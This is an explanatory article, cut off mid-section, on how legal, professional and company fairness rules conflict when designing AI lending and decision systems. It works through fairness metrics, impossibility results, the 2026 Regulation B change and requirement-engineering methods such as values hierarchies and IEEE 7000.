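# Conflicts between legal, professional and organisational fairness norms in designing AI decision systems

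## Three sources of fairness rules and what they measure

A decision system is software, often a trained model, that makes or informs decisions about individual people. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, employers to choose whom to interview, insurers to set prices, and public agencies to select benefit claims for investigation. Legislatures, professional bodies and the organisations that use these systems have written rules about what makes the decisions fair, and those rules often conflict.

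In a hypothetical case, a US lender uses a model to score personal loan applications. The federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids the lender to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other traits. The statisticians who validate the model follow a professional standard that a given score should correspond to the same chance of repayment in every group. In a published policy, the lender also promises to keep approval rates similar across groups. The model has to satisfy all three rules for the same applicants. Whether it can do so depends partly on how binding each rule is and partly on what each requires the lender to measure.

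### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

A legal norm is a fairness rule in a statute, regulation or court ruling. It binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and the state enforces it through inspections, fines and lawsuits. Protected characteristics are the traits on which the law forbids discrimination. In American lending, they include race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, age and the receipt of public assistance.

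Legal norms can change without new legislation, as lending law did in 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, writes Regulation B, the detailed rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Since 1977 Regulation B had said that Congress intended an "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody meant to discriminate. On April 22, 2026 the bureau issued a rule that removed the test and "affirmatively stated that ECOA does not recognize disparate-impact liability", according to the summary on its *12 CFR Part 1002* page. The rule took effect on July 21. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau told Congress that spring it had already stopped using the test in supervision. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact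 claims in August, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

Courts may still undo the change. The National Consumer Law Center, which advocates for borrowers, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the bureau has misread the statute, and fair-housing advocates are asking a federal court in Washington to vacate the rule. Two more organisations sued in Massachusetts on October 29, as Rouzer announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026). The effects test still applies to mortgages under the Fair Housing Act and to many kinds of credit under state law. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) warns mortgage lenders that they still risk liability under that test, although it welcomes the new rule. The federal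 change matters more for the lender of personal loans, because the Fair Housing Act mostly does not cover its products.

A professional norm is a fairness rule in the standards, code or guidelines of a profession or technical standards body. Committees of practitioners write it and tend to revise it slowly, by consensus. It binds members of the profession directly, and it affects others when a contract requires it or a court treats it as evidence of competent work. The usual penalties for breaking it are a failed audit, a lost certification or damaging expert testimony. One example relevant to scoring models is calibration, which *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes as a widely accepted fairness standard in educational and psychological testing. A test is calibrated if people with the same score have the same likelihood of the outcome whatever their group.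 Testers describe such a test as free from "predictive bias".

An organisational norm is a fairness rule that a company or public body sets for itself. Management writes the rule, which binds staff and any suppliers who accept it by contract. A review board may hold up the release of a model that breaks the rule, but an applicant refused by such a model can seldom enforce the rule directly. Management can also rewrite it at will. Google's 2018 AI principles made avoiding unfair bias one of seven objectives. In the February 2025 version, unfair bias appears in one clause of a point about design, testing and monitoring. Public bodies also choose their own rules. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, includes an exercise in which project teams select a definition of fairness that fits their system, and guidance on a "fairness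 position statement".

Most AI ethics guidelines include fairness, but the word covers different requirements. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 sets of guidelines, 19 of them from private companies and seven from professional associations or scientific societies. Justice or fairness appeared in 68. They grouped consistency, equality, inclusion, freedom from bias, access and the right to redress under that heading, so a developer could comply with one of these and miss another entirely.

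### How the rules refer to one another

Laws often state an aim and leave the technical detail to a standard. Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), for example, if a high-risk system follows a European standard that the EU has formally listed, regulators presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The committee drafting the standard therefore decides much of what the law will mean in practice, although it cannot change the law itself.

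Engineers have in turn borrowed from regulators. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) traces a considerable amount of technical work on fairness to the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that American agencies published in 1978 for hiring tests. Engineers have since applied it in settings it was not written for.

A company's policy may promise more than the law requires. A lender could keep checking its personal loans for unequal results after July 2026, for example, though Regulation B no longer requires it. If the lender publishes that promise, breaking it may be illegal, because American consumer-protection law forbids companies to deceive their customers. But a policy can go further only where the law allows it. The 2026 change to Regulation B also bars for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible for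 a special purpose credit program, which extends credit to disadvantaged people. A for-profit lender whose policy promised such a program for women has to withdraw or redesign it. Designers therefore need a way to order the rules, such as the values hierarchy, a tree that connects a general value to norms and those norms to design requirements.

### Unequal treatment and unequal results

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, as when a lender demands a higher score from women than from men. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if no one intended the harm. A minimum loan size might do this if one group mostly asks for small loans.

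Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, equates the European concepts of direct and indirect discrimination with the American concepts of disparate treatment and disparate impact. Leslie and colleagues do the same. Their example of indirect discrimination is a job advertisement that asks for native English speakers, which disadvantages people of other nationalities even if they are fluent. Wachter and colleagues warn that the European and American concepts are not equivalent, so a lender that operates on both continents should treat them as similar but check each law separately.

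The two kinds of discrimination differ most in the defences available. In EU law, direct discrimination is lawful only where the law expressly permits it. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination by showing that its practice pursues a legitimate aim and that the means are necessary and proportionate. Under the old commentary to Regulation B, a lender could similarly keep a practice with unequal effects if the practice met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory alternative could not reasonably meet as well.

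Proxies blur the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact in models. A proxy is an input that is not a protected characteristic but carries information about one. For example, a postal code can reveal a good deal about ethnicity. If a lender picks postal codes in order to keep a minority out, it commits disparate treatment by indirect means, and the commentary to the 2026 rule still treats proxies chosen with that intention as unlawful. If a training procedure selects the same postal codes because they predict default, intent is much harder to find, and a claimant would normally rely on disparate impact. Either way, the applicant has little evidence. Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that someone refused by a bank's website cannot see whether the system also refuses a disproportionate share of women. Only statistics across many applicants can reveal that, and those statistics depend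 on what one chooses to compare.

### Three measures and 2,000 applicants

Three comparisons recur in the debate. The selection-rate ratio divides one group's rate of favourable decisions by the rate for the most favoured group. Error-rate parity holds when every group has the same rate of wrongful approvals and the same rate of wrongful refusals. Predictive parity holds when, among people given the same prediction, the outcome occurs at the same rate in every group. Chouldechova applies it to the people on one side of a cut-off, such as the applicants a lender approves.

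Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay, so the groups' base rates are 80% and 60%. If the lender predicts repayment perfectly and approves exactly the people who will repay, it makes no errors in either group and every approved applicant repays. Error-rate parity and predictive parity therefore both hold. But the selection-rate ratio is 60/80, or 0.75, which is below the four-fifths (0.8) threshold in the American rule of thumb for hiring.

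The lender could equalise approvals by accepting 700 people from each group. It must then refuse 100 applicants in A who would have repaid and approve 100 of the 400 in B who would default, a false positive rate of 25% in B. The share of approved applicants who repay stays at 100% in A and drops to 85.7% (600 of 700) in B. The defaults also hurt the borrowers, who end up with debts and a damaged credit record.

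The lender can reach 700 and 700 only by treating the groups differently. Each of the 100 good applicants it turned away in A would have got a loan as a member of B. If the groups differ by race or sex, this looks very much like disparate treatment. The Mortgage Bankers Association has made a version of this argument in court against New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, saying that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law bars (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). The example only partly supports the association, because it assumes a perfect predictor, which leaves the lender no other way to close the gap. A real model makes mistakes, and a lender can sometimes narrow the gap by finding better inputs, without looking at anyone's group.

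### Why the measures conflict

Real models also bring a further conflict, this time between predictive parity and error-rate parity. Chouldechova shows it with an identity that links four quantities within any group. For the lender, let p be the base rate of repayment and PPV (positive predictive value) the share of approved applicants who repay. FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of would-be defaulters whom the lender approves. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of good applicants whom it refuses. Then:

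FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The identity follows from counting. In a group of N applicants, the lender approves pN(1 − FNR) people who repay. For each of them, it approves (1 − PPV)/PPV people who do not. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrongful approvals, and dividing by the (1 − p)N would-be defaulters gives the false positive rate. For group B under equal approvals, p/(1 − p) is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. PPV is 6/7, so (1 − PPV)/PPV is 1/6. The lender refused no good applicant in B, so 1 − FNR is 1. The false positive rate is therefore 1.5 × 1/6 × 1 = 0.25, which matches the 25% found above.

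If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first term of the identity differs between them. Their false positive rates must therefore differ too, unless PPV is 100% and there are no wrongful approvals. For example, if 90% of approved applicants repay in each group and the model wrongly refuses 10% of good applicants in each, the rate of wrongful approvals must be 40% in A and 15% in B. No adjustment can equalise these two rates without changing at least one of the other figures.

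| | Approved, A / B | Good applicants refused, A / B | Would-be defaulters approved, A / B | Approved who repay, A / B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictor | 800 / 600 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 100% / 100% |
| Equal approvals | 700 / 700 | 12.5% / 0% | 0% / 25% | 100% / 85.7% |
| Imperfect model | 800 / 600 | 10% / 10% | 40% / 15% | 90% / 90% |

Buyl and De Bie explain in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness* (2022) that equal error rates and equal selection rates are also incompatible, except in trivial cases. If both groups have the same error rates, their selection rates differ by the gap in base rates multiplied by (1 − FNR − FPR). With a 20-point gap, the selection rates are equal only if the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers, which would make the model useless.

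Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related theorem about three conditions on scores, before anyone has chosen a cut-off. Calibration within groups requires, for example, that 70% of the people in each group who receive a score of 0.7 have the outcome. Balance for the positive class requires that people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups. Balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it. All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. If the conditions hold approximately, the data must be close to one of those two cases, and the closer the conditions are to holding exactly, the closer the data must be. The theorem also applies to human judges of risk, and it holds even if the lender knows the exact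 probability of repayment for every type of applicant.

Both papers responded to a public dispute over COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants for their risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported in 2016 that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so a tool with predictive parity had to produce unequal error rates.

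That last figure reflects only what was recorded. Buyl and De Bie object that if the police watch one group more closely, arrests are a poor stand-in for crimes, and nobody can compute the true error rates. Lenders have a milder version of the problem, because they never learn whether the people they refused would have repaid. The mathematics uses base rates as inputs and does not explain how they came about.

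### Which source favours which measure

Law on disparate impact and indirect discrimination tends to involve comparing selection rates or, almost equivalently, each group's share of the people advantaged and disadvantaged by a decision. When European courts have used statistics, they have applied two tests of this kind, according to Wachter and colleagues. Demographic disparity exists if a protected group's share of the disadvantaged is larger than its share of the advantaged. Negative dominance is stricter, requiring the group to make up a majority of the disadvantaged and a minority of the advantaged, and courts typically want a figure nearer 80 or 90% than a bare majority. Neither test requires knowing who would have repaid a loan, for example, so both can be used where the true outcome is unknown.

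Under the perfect predictor, group B makes up 400 of the 600 refused applicants (67%) and 600 of the 1,400 approved (43%). This is demographic disparity and, under the bare-majority version, also negative dominance. If B had only 100 applicants, with the same approval rate as before, it would make up 17% of the refused and 7% of the approved. Demographic disparity would remain, but negative dominance would disappear merely because the group is smaller. Wachter and colleagues want courts to drop negative dominance for this reason, and the example supports their argument.

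The testing profession favours calibration, which is closely related to predictive parity. Calibration suits the profession because its members have to vouch for what a score means. Error-rate parity has less basis in law and professional codes, though researchers and journalists have pressed for it. Most lending models that use it probably do so because someone in the organisation chose it. Of the three sources, organisations have the widest choice of measures and the least outside supervision of that choice.

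### A measure is not a legal test

Wachter and colleagues found that EU courts have set no fixed metric or threshold, so neither a ratio of 0.75 nor one of 0.95 settles whether a lender has broken the law. Judges decide case by case whom to compare, how serious the harm is and which evidence counts, and they have often relied on common sense without any statistics. The choice of comparison can reverse a finding. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants overall, yet women had higher acceptance rates than men in most of the departments that Buyl and De Bie use as their example. More women had applied to departments that rejected most applicants.

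Statistics of this kind are also only the first step in a European case. If the claimant's initial evidence is convincing, the burden of proof shifts to the organisation, which may dispute the link to the protected characteristic or justify the practice. The lender would argue that its refusals track repayment. A court would then ask whether the model is necessary and proportionate to that aim. Wachter and colleagues doubt that purely economic reasons would be enough.

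They warn that this openness lets developers pick whichever metric makes their system look best. They propose that systems produce a standard set of statistics on group outcomes as evidence, while judges still decide what is lawful. The weight of such evidence still depends on the forum. In a claim over a personal loan under the amended Regulation B, a ratio of 0.75 would not suffice without proof of intent, but in a state that recognises disparate impact, the same ratio could require the lender to defend its model.

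## Turning fairness rules into system requirements

The lender's three rules in the opening example are not yet precise enough for an engineer to test the model against them. A ban on discrimination by sex leaves open whether the model may use inputs that correlate with sex. A promise of similar approval rates leaves open how similar they must be, over what period and between which groups. Someone has to settle these details before the model goes live, and it will be the programmer who writes the code if managers, lawyers and statisticians do not.

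### Values, norms and requirements

In 2013 Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, proposed the values hierarchy to make such choices visible. The top level is a general value, such as fairness or privacy. The middle level contains norms, which *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes as properties or capabilities that a technology should have to support the value. The bottom level contains design requirements, which engineers can build and test. In the paper's example, the people affected by a system take privacy to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Consent then becomes an opt-in box, and confidentiality becomes a type of encryption that lets computers process data without decrypting it.

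Van de Poel's example was housing for hens. The value is animal welfare, and one norm under it is that hens should have enough living space. The requirements under that norm include at least 450 cm² of floor per hen and a height of 40 cm over at least 65% of the area, according to *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018), the Delft Design for Values Institute's account of a lecture he gave.

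Van de Poel calls the downward step specification. In slides that KNVI, a Dutch association of IT professionals, has put online, he distinguishes it from conceptualisation, which clarifies what a value means in general. Specification makes the value definite enough to guide decisions in a particular context, so it requires knowledge of the field, such as how much room a hen needs to turn round or how often borrowers with a given income default.

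In the tree, a requirement exists "for the sake of" the norm above it, and a norm for the sake of the value above it. Aizenberg and van den Hoven list four forms of this relation, and a lender would encounter all of them. A letter explaining a refusal is a means to informing the applicant. Reaching a target for loans in poorer districts contributes to wider access to credit. Keeping records of past decisions enables the lender to find a gap between groups, but does not close it. Translating the application form removes an obstacle for people who read little English.

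Values and system requirements cannot be deduced from each other. Animal welfare does not entail 450 cm² of cage space per hen rather than 600, and norms that capture privacy in a hospital may be irrelevant in a shop. An auditor who finds that a lender's model does not use sex cannot deduce why, because the lender may have wanted equal treatment or may only have feared a lawsuit.

### What makes a specification adequate

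Since nobody can prove a specification correct, van de Poel asked when one is adequate. *Towards Engineering AI Software for Fairness* (Lazo, 2020), a master's thesis at Delft, summarises his two conditions: each norm should be an appropriate response to the value, and the norms together should be a sufficient one. Ignoring race and sex would be an appropriate norm for a lender but hardly sufficient on its own, because proxies would remain. *Governance by Glass-Box* (2019), which applies the same approach to AI, requires norms so comprehensive that fulfilling them counts as adhering to the value. This is hard to achieve for fairness, because people disagree about what adhering to it would involve.

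A requirement should in turn be more specific than its norm about where it applies, what it aims at or how to achieve it. Lazo adds two checks from later work by van de Poel and Peter Kroes. Construct validity is the extent to which a requirement measures the value above it, and content validity is whether the requirements cover all of the value's relevant aspects. The lender's approval rates could fail on construct validity, because the rate for one group may look excellent even if branches discourage its members from applying.

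A precise requirement can still be a poor one. From 1988, European law required new cages to provide at least 450 cm² per hen, which is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper. In 1999 the EU decided to ban such bare cages from 2012. At the Delft lecture, a listener asked whether someone who cares about animal welfare should design a battery cage at all. Van de Poel agreed that the question matters morally but said that his approach does not cover it. A lender could likewise draw up a careful hierarchy for a loan that should not be sold.

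In *Towards Systematic Specification and Verification of Fairness Requirements*, Ramadan, Ruohonen and colleagues (2025) criticise a requirement that a loan system treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A tester cannot tell whether "fairly" refers to approval rates, error rates or something else. "Financial background" might include income, employment history or place of residence. A lender has good reason to consider some of these, but some can act as proxies for protected characteristics. The requirement also fails to take account of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

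They propose that a verifiable requirement should identify at least four things: the people it protects, the protected characteristics the system should not use to distinguish between them, the inputs it may justifiably use even if groups fare differently as a result, and the notion of fairness to apply. For the lender's promise on approvals, the people might be applicants for personal loans, the protected characteristics might be race and sex, the justifiable inputs might be income and existing debts, and the notion of fairness might be the selection-rate ratio. A tester would also need a threshold for the ratio and a period over which to measure it.

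### A hierarchy for the lender

The table sets out a hierarchy for the lender, with fairness as the value above all five norms. In the right-hand column, the 30-day limit comes from Regulation B. The other figures are illustrative, and the lender would have to choose its own.

| Norm | Source | Force | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not treat applicants differently because of a protected characteristic | Law: Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Regulation B | Regulators and applicants can sue | The model takes no protected characteristic as an input. It approves everyone with an estimated chance of repayment of 70% or more, and nobody else |
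| Tell refused applicants why | Law: the same act and regulation | Regulators and applicants can sue | Each refusal letter gives the main reasons behind the score, within 30 days of a completed application |
| A score should mean the same in every group | Profession: testing and validation standards | Failed audit, damaging expert testimony | Within each band of scores, repayment rates differ between groups by at most three percentage points over a year |
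| Keep approval rates similar | Company: published policy | Internal review; possible liability for deceiving customers | The selection-rate ratio is at least 0.9 in every quarter |
| Let applicants contest a refusal | Company: customer policy | Internal review | A loan officer who had no part in the decision reviews each appeal within 14 days and can reverse the refusal |

Even legal requirements leave designers with choices. Regulation B lets a statistically sound credit scoring system use an applicant's age, as long as age does not count against applicants aged 62 or over. A lender that excludes age altogether goes further than the regulation requires, perhaps because that rule is easier to check.

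The letter of reasons serves two norms. It tells applicants why the lender refused them, as the law demands, and it enables them to contest the decision, as company policy promises, because they can hardly argue against a refusal without knowing the reason for it. If the lender recorded only the legal source of the requirement, a later team might cut the letter to the legal minimum and weaken the appeals process without noticing.

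An input that the table excludes can still influence a decision through a score from another system. Ramadan and colleagues describe a bank in which one AI component checks identities and produces a risk score for money laundering. It uses nationality and place of birth, which anti-money-laundering rules justify. A separate component then uses that score to set credit limits. An engineer who inspected only the credit model would not find nationality among its inputs, even though nationality had influenced the result. The requirement therefore has to cover the whole chain of systems, including the scores that one model passes to another.

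### Two requirements that clash

The single cut-off and the limit on the approval gap cannot both hold for the lender's applicants. Each group again has 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in group A and 600 in group B would repay. Suppose the model is perfectly calibrated but can only sort people into two bands, with a 90% and a 40% chance of repayment. It must then put 800 people from A in the upper band and 200 in the lower. For B, the split must be 400 and 600, since 90% of 400 plus 40% of 600 is 600.

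With a cut-off of 70%, the lender approves 800 people in A and 400 in B. The selection-rate ratio is 0.5, far below the 0.9 in its policy. To reach 0.9 without turning away anyone else in A, the lender has to approve 720 people in B, including 320 from the lower band. It would still refuse all 200 people in A who had the same score as those 320. About 192 of the 320 would default, and the share of approved borrowers in B who repay would fall from 90% to 68%.

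Better data would raise the ratio, but not enough, because even a perfect predictor would bring it only to 0.75. The scores stay calibrated throughout, so the conflict is between a legal norm and the company's promise to its customers, and does not involve the professional norm in the table.

### Locating the disagreement

Van de Poel suggested at the lecture that people can use the hierarchy to map their opinions and find where they conflict. According to the Delft Design for Values Institute's account, they may conflict over the meaning of a value, a norm, a requirement or the trade-offs between values. The account also argues for a fourth level in the hierarchy, between values and norms, to show which meaning of a value the designers chose.

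In a conflict over meaning, one manager at the lender might think fairness means judging each applicant by the likelihood of repayment, while another might think it means giving historically excluded groups real access to credit. Changing the ratio from 0.9 to 0.85 will satisfy neither, because they do not agree that the ratio measures fairness.

Two people who agree on what fairness means can still disagree over norms. Both may want the model to be equally reliable for every group, but one asks for predictive parity and the other for error-rate parity. ProPublica and Northpointe largely disagreed in this way over COMPAS. Evidence about base rates helps because it shows whether the model could satisfy both norms.

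Conflicts over requirements are the easiest to resolve. Colleagues who agree that approval rates should be similar may still disagree about whether to check them quarterly or yearly, or whether small branches have enough applicants for the rates to be meaningful. A statistician can often settle such questions. The lender cannot resolve the clash between the single cut-off and the approval gap by choosing better numbers, even though the clash involves two numbers. That dispute becomes one about norms, and perhaps about the meaning of fairness.

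In 2015 van de Poel gave a stricter definition of a value conflict, with three conditions. First, someone has to choose between at least two options, and at least two values are relevant to the choice. Second, at least two of those values pick out different options as best. Third, no single value trumps all the others. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. The definition also applies to norms. The lender has to choose between one cut-off and separate cut-offs for the two groups. Equal treatment favours the single cut-off and similar approval rates favour separate ones, so the first two conditions hold. The third depends on whether law trumps company policy.

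### Does law simply outrank the rest?

Many lawyers and managers would say that the law outranks other norms. The lender cannot opt out of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it can rewrite its own policy at any time. The act also comes from elected legislators, unlike the policy. On this view, the lender should rank its options by legality and consult other norms only to break ties, which would leave no value conflict in van de Poel's sense.

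Ranking law first is right for the clash over cut-offs, because the law clearly prohibits a specific practice. If the groups differ by race or sex, separate cut-offs are disparate treatment, and a promise to customers is no defence. The lender has to change the promise, for example by committing to search for inputs that narrow the gap and to publish the ratio each year. Ranking law first also settles the earlier case of the for-profit lender, because the 2026 rule clearly forbids its credit program for women.

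The reply works less well when laws conflict. The Mortgage Bankers Association alleges such a conflict between state and federal law in its suit against New Jersey. In Europe, Ramadan and colleagues describe a similar conflict between the AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be audited for bias, and data-protection law, which in most cases forbids processing sensitive personal data. Legal systems have ways to rank their rules, and a federal statute can displace a state one. But a court may take years to settle which rule prevails, and the lender has to run some model in the meantime.

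When the law is vague, a designer who gives it absolute priority still does not know which inputs to remove. EU courts apply no fixed threshold for indirect discrimination, and in American lending, the ban on using proxies with discriminatory intent sets no numerical limit on how closely an input may correlate with race. Ranking law above professional norms also does not help where legislators leave the detail to a technical standard, as in the AI Act, because the professional norm then supplies the content of the legal one.

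Finally, much of the law sets only a minimum. Suppose the lender has two lawful models. One is slightly better calibrated and has a selection-rate ratio of 0.72, while the other has a ratio of 0.81. The validators prefer the first, the policy team prefers the second, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not determine which to use. The removal of the federal effects test has made this situation more common for personal loans. Aizenberg and van den Hoven argue more generally that designing for values, rather than for established law, can produce requirements that go beyond what the law currently covers.

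Legal priority therefore works best as a filter that removes clearly unlawful options. Designers then have to choose among the rest by some other means, and van de Poel discusses six such methods. The hierarchy should record where each norm comes from and how binding it is, so that the team can see which norms it may bargain over.

### An early attempt at a fairness tree

In a 2020 thesis, Lazo tried to give software engineers a ready-made hierarchy for fairness. It draws on organisational justice, the social science of when people regard decisions at work as fair, and divides fairness into four dimensions: distributive (whether people get what they deserve or need), procedural (whether the decision-maker reached the decision fairly), informational (how well someone explains the decision) and interpersonal (how people are treated along the way). The hierarchy breaks these dimensions down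 into 36 norms according to the thesis's abstract, or 31 according to its conclusion. The norms include consistency over time, the chance to contest a decision and respect for privacy.

Lazo worked through the tree for an imaginary regional bank that receives more than 100 loan applications a day, and excluded some norms. "Decision control", for instance, would give applicants influence over the outcome, and Lazo argued that they should not decide how the bank allocates its money. "Process control" led to the requirements that applicants can explain in their own words why they want the loan and can cancel an application before the decision without harming their record.

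The exercise also revealed conflicts between requirements. One was that applicants could withhold consent to the use of their data, and another was that people in similar financial positions be treated similarly. The bank cannot show that it treats two people alike if one has withheld the relevant figures. Lazo had classed both as hard requirements, which rules out a trade-off, and so proposed rewriting one of them. For example, the right to withhold data might cover only non-financial information.

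Accuracy and suppressing unwanted bias were both soft requirements, and here Lazo did allow a trade-off, rating accuracy as "fairly more important" with a score of 6 on a scale from 0 to 9. The bias requirement barred the system from using information unrelated to the loan, directly or through proxies. A lawyer would object that part of this requirement may be a legal duty, which the bank cannot weigh against accuracy. The tree lists lawfulness as one norm under procedural fairness but does not mark which of the other norms the law also imposes.

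Twelve staff, students and graduates of Delft then tried a prototype built in Excel. Each designed a loan system and audited another design in a session of about an hour. In roughly half an hour of design work, they wrote between three and four requirements each on average and made about 17 explicit design decisions. Eleven of the 12 rated the tool useful overall, and nine agreed that it had helped them find conflicts. They were less convinced that it helped them choose a design. Only seven said they would accept a refusal by the audited system as fair, although all had read the same document. Two remarked that a design on paper does not guarantee how the finished software will behave.

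These results are opinions from a small number of participants. The experiment had no comparison group working without the tool, so it cannot show that the tool led to better requirements, let alone fairer loans. It also did not test how people resolve conflicts, because that would have needed real stakeholders. The method of finding conflicts scales badly. Participants compared requirements in pairs, and one made 36 comparisons to find two conflicts. With one requirement for each of 36 norms, there would be 630 pairs. The result more likely to hold up is that people with little background in fairness found the list of norms a helpful prompt, and several said they would have missed some points without it.

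### IEEE 7000

The engineering association IEEE turned the same task into a standard process in 2021. Under IEEE 7000, a project team describes how a planned system will work and whom it will affect, then collects the values at stake from those people and ranks them. The team uses the ranked values to derive "ethical value requirements", which play roughly the role of norms, and uses these to derive requirements for the system itself. It also assesses the risk that the design will not meet them, and keeps a register of values and decisions so that others can trace each requirement to its reason. ISO, the international standards body, adopted the text in 2022.

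The process begins with values. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) defends this order, arguing that designers need positive values before they can identify good norms. It describes norms as culture-specific ideas of acceptable conduct. This argument is somewhat persuasive for company policies, which may only copy what competitors do. A lender has less freedom with legal norms, which apply whatever values a workshop produces, but it can still start from each legal norm and ask what purpose it serves.

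IEEE 7000 does not prescribe a fairness measure or a threshold, so two lenders could both follow it carefully and reach opposite decisions on approval rates. Conformity is evidence that a team considered fairness methodically, but an auditor would still have to examine the measure and threshold it chose.

### How practitioners handle fairness requirements

Few teams seem to work in such an orderly way. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) asked 26 people who had worked on AI projects in 23 countries the same 15 open questions, then sorted the answers into themes. Some participants at first confused fairness with accuracy, but later mentioned data quality, sensitive attributes and accountability. Participants described practices such as cleaning and rebalancing data, but their teams applied these inconsistently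 and did not fully document the requirements. Teams often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness.

A team can rebalance a dataset without ever writing down how large a gap would be unacceptable. In the hierarchy, such a team has gone straight from the value to a technical fix. It then has no threshold to test the result against, which may be one reason the participants found validation difficult.

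The sample limits what one can infer about lenders. Only three of the 26 participants worked in finance or banking, while many worked on computer vision or remote sensing, where a system may make no decisions about individuals. None was a lawyer or compliance officer. A bank's legal department might keep much better records of its fairness requirements than these engineers do, and this sample could not have shown that.

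Ramadan and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the fact that the relevant law and expertise are spread across many documents and often implicit. They want to collect this knowledge in knowledge graphs, which are networks of concepts and relations that software can search. One graph would hold general knowledge about fairness and law, and another would hold the facts of a particular field. A tool would then help engineers fill in a template for each requirement, and a companion tool would check designs and code against those requirements. Security engineers already use such graphs to update requirements when someone discovers a new vulnerability. A similar alert would have been useful to lenders when Regulation B changed in 2026. However, this is a position paper and reports no trial. People would also still have to choose between conflicting norms, since a graph could store both.

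Broccia, Lelii and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Hazard Analysis for Socio-Technical Processes*, have gone further in testing their method. They borrow from safety engineering, where analysts look for conditions that could lead to an accident before anyone builds the system. Their analysts map a process, including the people and software involved, and search each step for ways unfairness could arise. They grade every hazard by impact and likelihood, and write a requirement to prevent or contain it. In an invented recruitment process, three analysts found eight hazards, including a recruiter who relies too heavily on an AI ranking. One remedy was an independent human review.

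Twelve academics in two focus groups found the method clear but said that judgements of impact and likelihood were subjective. The researchers then applied it to recruitment at an international machinery company and a public higher-education institution. Staff described how hiring worked and checked the resulting maps, while the researchers carried out the analysis. Hazards affected up to 27% of the elements in a process. The staff confirmed that the hazards were relevant and that most of the proposed remedies were appropriate, but warned that local circumstances might prevent some of them. This is better evidence than Lazo had because it comes from working organisations, but it consists of the staff's judgement of an analysis that experts did for them and does not show whether hiring became fairer.

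The grading also treats the three sources of norms alike. The highest grade of impact covers hazards that may produce systemic unfairness, potentially in breach of ethical principles, organisational policies or legal requirements. If analysts consider such a hazard rare, its overall risk is only "medium", even if it would breach the law. A minor incident can rank lower still, even if it is illegal. In many countries, a recruiter who asks one candidate about plans to have children may be breaking the law, yet analysts could reasonably grade the hazard as low in impact. An organisation using the method would need to record separately which hazards involve a breach of law, so that it does not leave them in place because of a low score.

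## Consumer lending in the United States

American lenders have been testing decision systems for discrimination longer than almost anyone else. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act dates from 1974, and lenders have relied on statistical scoring for most of the time since. Outsiders knew little about how the testing worked, partly because regulators keep their examinations of lenders confidential. *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) gives the first empirical account, based on a thematic analysis of interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators from dozens of organisations.

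The sample includes nobody from a small lender or a state regulator, and the interviewees had reasons to describe their own work favourably. Many still criticised their employers, which makes those criticisms more credible. The interviews took place before the CFPB removed the effects test from Regulation B in 2026, so the checks interviewees described have since lost part of their legal basis.

Financial regulators can send examiners to a lender without first receiving a complaint, a power that most civil rights agencies lack. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, mostly acts on complaints. Interviewees told Black and colleagues that financial regulators' examinations influenced their work far more than the threat of private lawsuits did. Every interviewee who worked for a lender covered by the act described a team dedicated to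 fair lending. A covered lender is responsible for complying even if it buys its scores from a vendor, because the act does not cover companies that only sell scores.

### How a lender reviews a model

Staff begin a review by rating the model's risk, based on what it does and how directly its output affects a customer. A model that approves loans or sets interest rates gets the fullest review, while one that predicts how many people will phone a call centre might get almost none.

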